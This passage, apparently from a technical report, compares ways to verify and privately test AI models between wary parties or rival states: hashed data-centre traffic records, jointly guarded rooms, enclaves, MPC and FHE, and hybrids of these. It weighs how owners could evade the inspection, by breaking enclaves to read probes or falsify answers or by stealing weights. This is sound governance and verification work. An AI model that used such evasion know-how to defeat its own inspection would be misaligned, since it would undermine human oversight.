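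Cankaya and colleagues apply the splitter idea to a whole data centre. Devices on every cable to the outside world hash all the traffic, and the inspector receives only the hashes. The inspector can later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. The developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In a private test, such records could help show that the tested model is the one the data centre runs.

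Cankaya treats the isolated room as "plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", to be used if they mature enough to become the better choice. The argument for the room assumes that states want to avoid being caught, and so will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure is greater than the expected gain. This reasoning suits rules that a state would have to break repeatedly, because inspectors need to catch only one violation. It is less suited to protecting the weights of a leading model, because a thief needs to succeed only once and might accept a diplomatic crisis in return.

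Cankaya's design is mainly for checking what an owner's computers have done. In a secret test, it would have to protect both sides equally, because the owner's computer would hold the inspector's questions and the inspector's computer would hold the weights. Neither side could take its computer back afterwards, so they would probably have to destroy the memory together.

### The best case for each route

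Enclaves work best when the parties are commercially wary of each other but not enemies. For example, a safety institute could test a company's model on a cloud provider that has no stake in the result, using benchmark questions the institute plans to retire within a year. A successful attack would only slightly inflate the company's score, and discovery would harm the company far more than the higher score would help it. Enclaves are also the only method in this comparison that outside inspectors have used on a proprietary model of this class.

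A jointly guarded room suits rival states that have already agreed to let inspectors into each other's facilities. It can handle the largest models and longest agent runs at ordinary speed. The states must rely on their own guards and engineers to notice anything that leaves the room, a safeguard closer to traditional arms control than to cryptography.

MPC with a dealer suits organisations that can agree on a neutral dealer and need only short answers. Two states could use the slower version without a dealer. Each would run it on machines it chose itself, and neither would have to let in a foreign inspector.

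The case for FHE is strongest when the questions are few, short and highly classified. Breaking open the owner's computer reveals only ciphertext. Mathematicians from both states can study the assumption that protects the questions, whereas neither state can fully examine the other's chips. The owner could still store the encrypted questions and decrypt them later if a better attack is found.

### Combining enclaves with encryption

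Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) survey commercial private inference in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* and expect a gradual move away from trusting hardware. Enclaves can already serve large models. Designs that add cryptography to enclaves rely less on the hardware but take more computation, and FHE is the long-term goal. How much combining the two helps an inspection depends on which secrets the enclave holds.

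One option is to give the enclave only the steps that FHE handles badly. The owner multiplies the encrypted activations by its weights and passes the result to an enclave that holds the inspector's key. The enclave decrypts the result, computes the softmax in the ordinary way and encrypts the output. This eliminates bootstrapping and polynomial approximations, and the weights never enter the enclave. But an owner who breaks the enclave obtains the key and can read every probe, so the inspector has to trust the chip as much as before.

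The reverse arrangement is more useful between rivals. The owner runs the entire FHE computation inside an enclave that does not hold the key. The attestation shows that the owner used the agreed program and the committed weights. Proving this would otherwise require a slow zero-knowledge proof. An owner who breaks this enclave can falsify the answers but cannot read the questions.

MPC can use enclaves in a similar way. Each party runs its half of a semi-honest protocol in an enclave, and the attestations show that neither has changed the program. A party that can only read its own enclave's memory sees only its own shares, but if it can also change the program, it can cheat as a malicious party would.

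| Combination | What an owner gains by breaking its enclave | What the combination removes |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave for softmax and refreshing, FHE for the rest | Every probe | Bootstrapping and approximations, but not trust in the chip |
| FHE computation inside an enclave without the key | The ability to falsify answers | Trust in the chip for secrecy, and the need for a separate proof |
| Semi-honest MPC inside two enclaves | The ability to break the protocol's rules | The assumption that parties follow the rules, as long as the enclaves hold |

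The two lower combinations protect the inspector's secrets better than an enclave alone, but they run no faster than ordinary FHE or MPC. An inspector could limit the delay by reserving FHE for its most sensitive questions, say 200 classified multiple-choice ones, and putting thousands of ordinary questions to the model in an enclave. At the projected 36 minutes per prompt for a trillion-parameter model, the classified questions would take five days on one eight-processor machine, if the model fitted in its memory.
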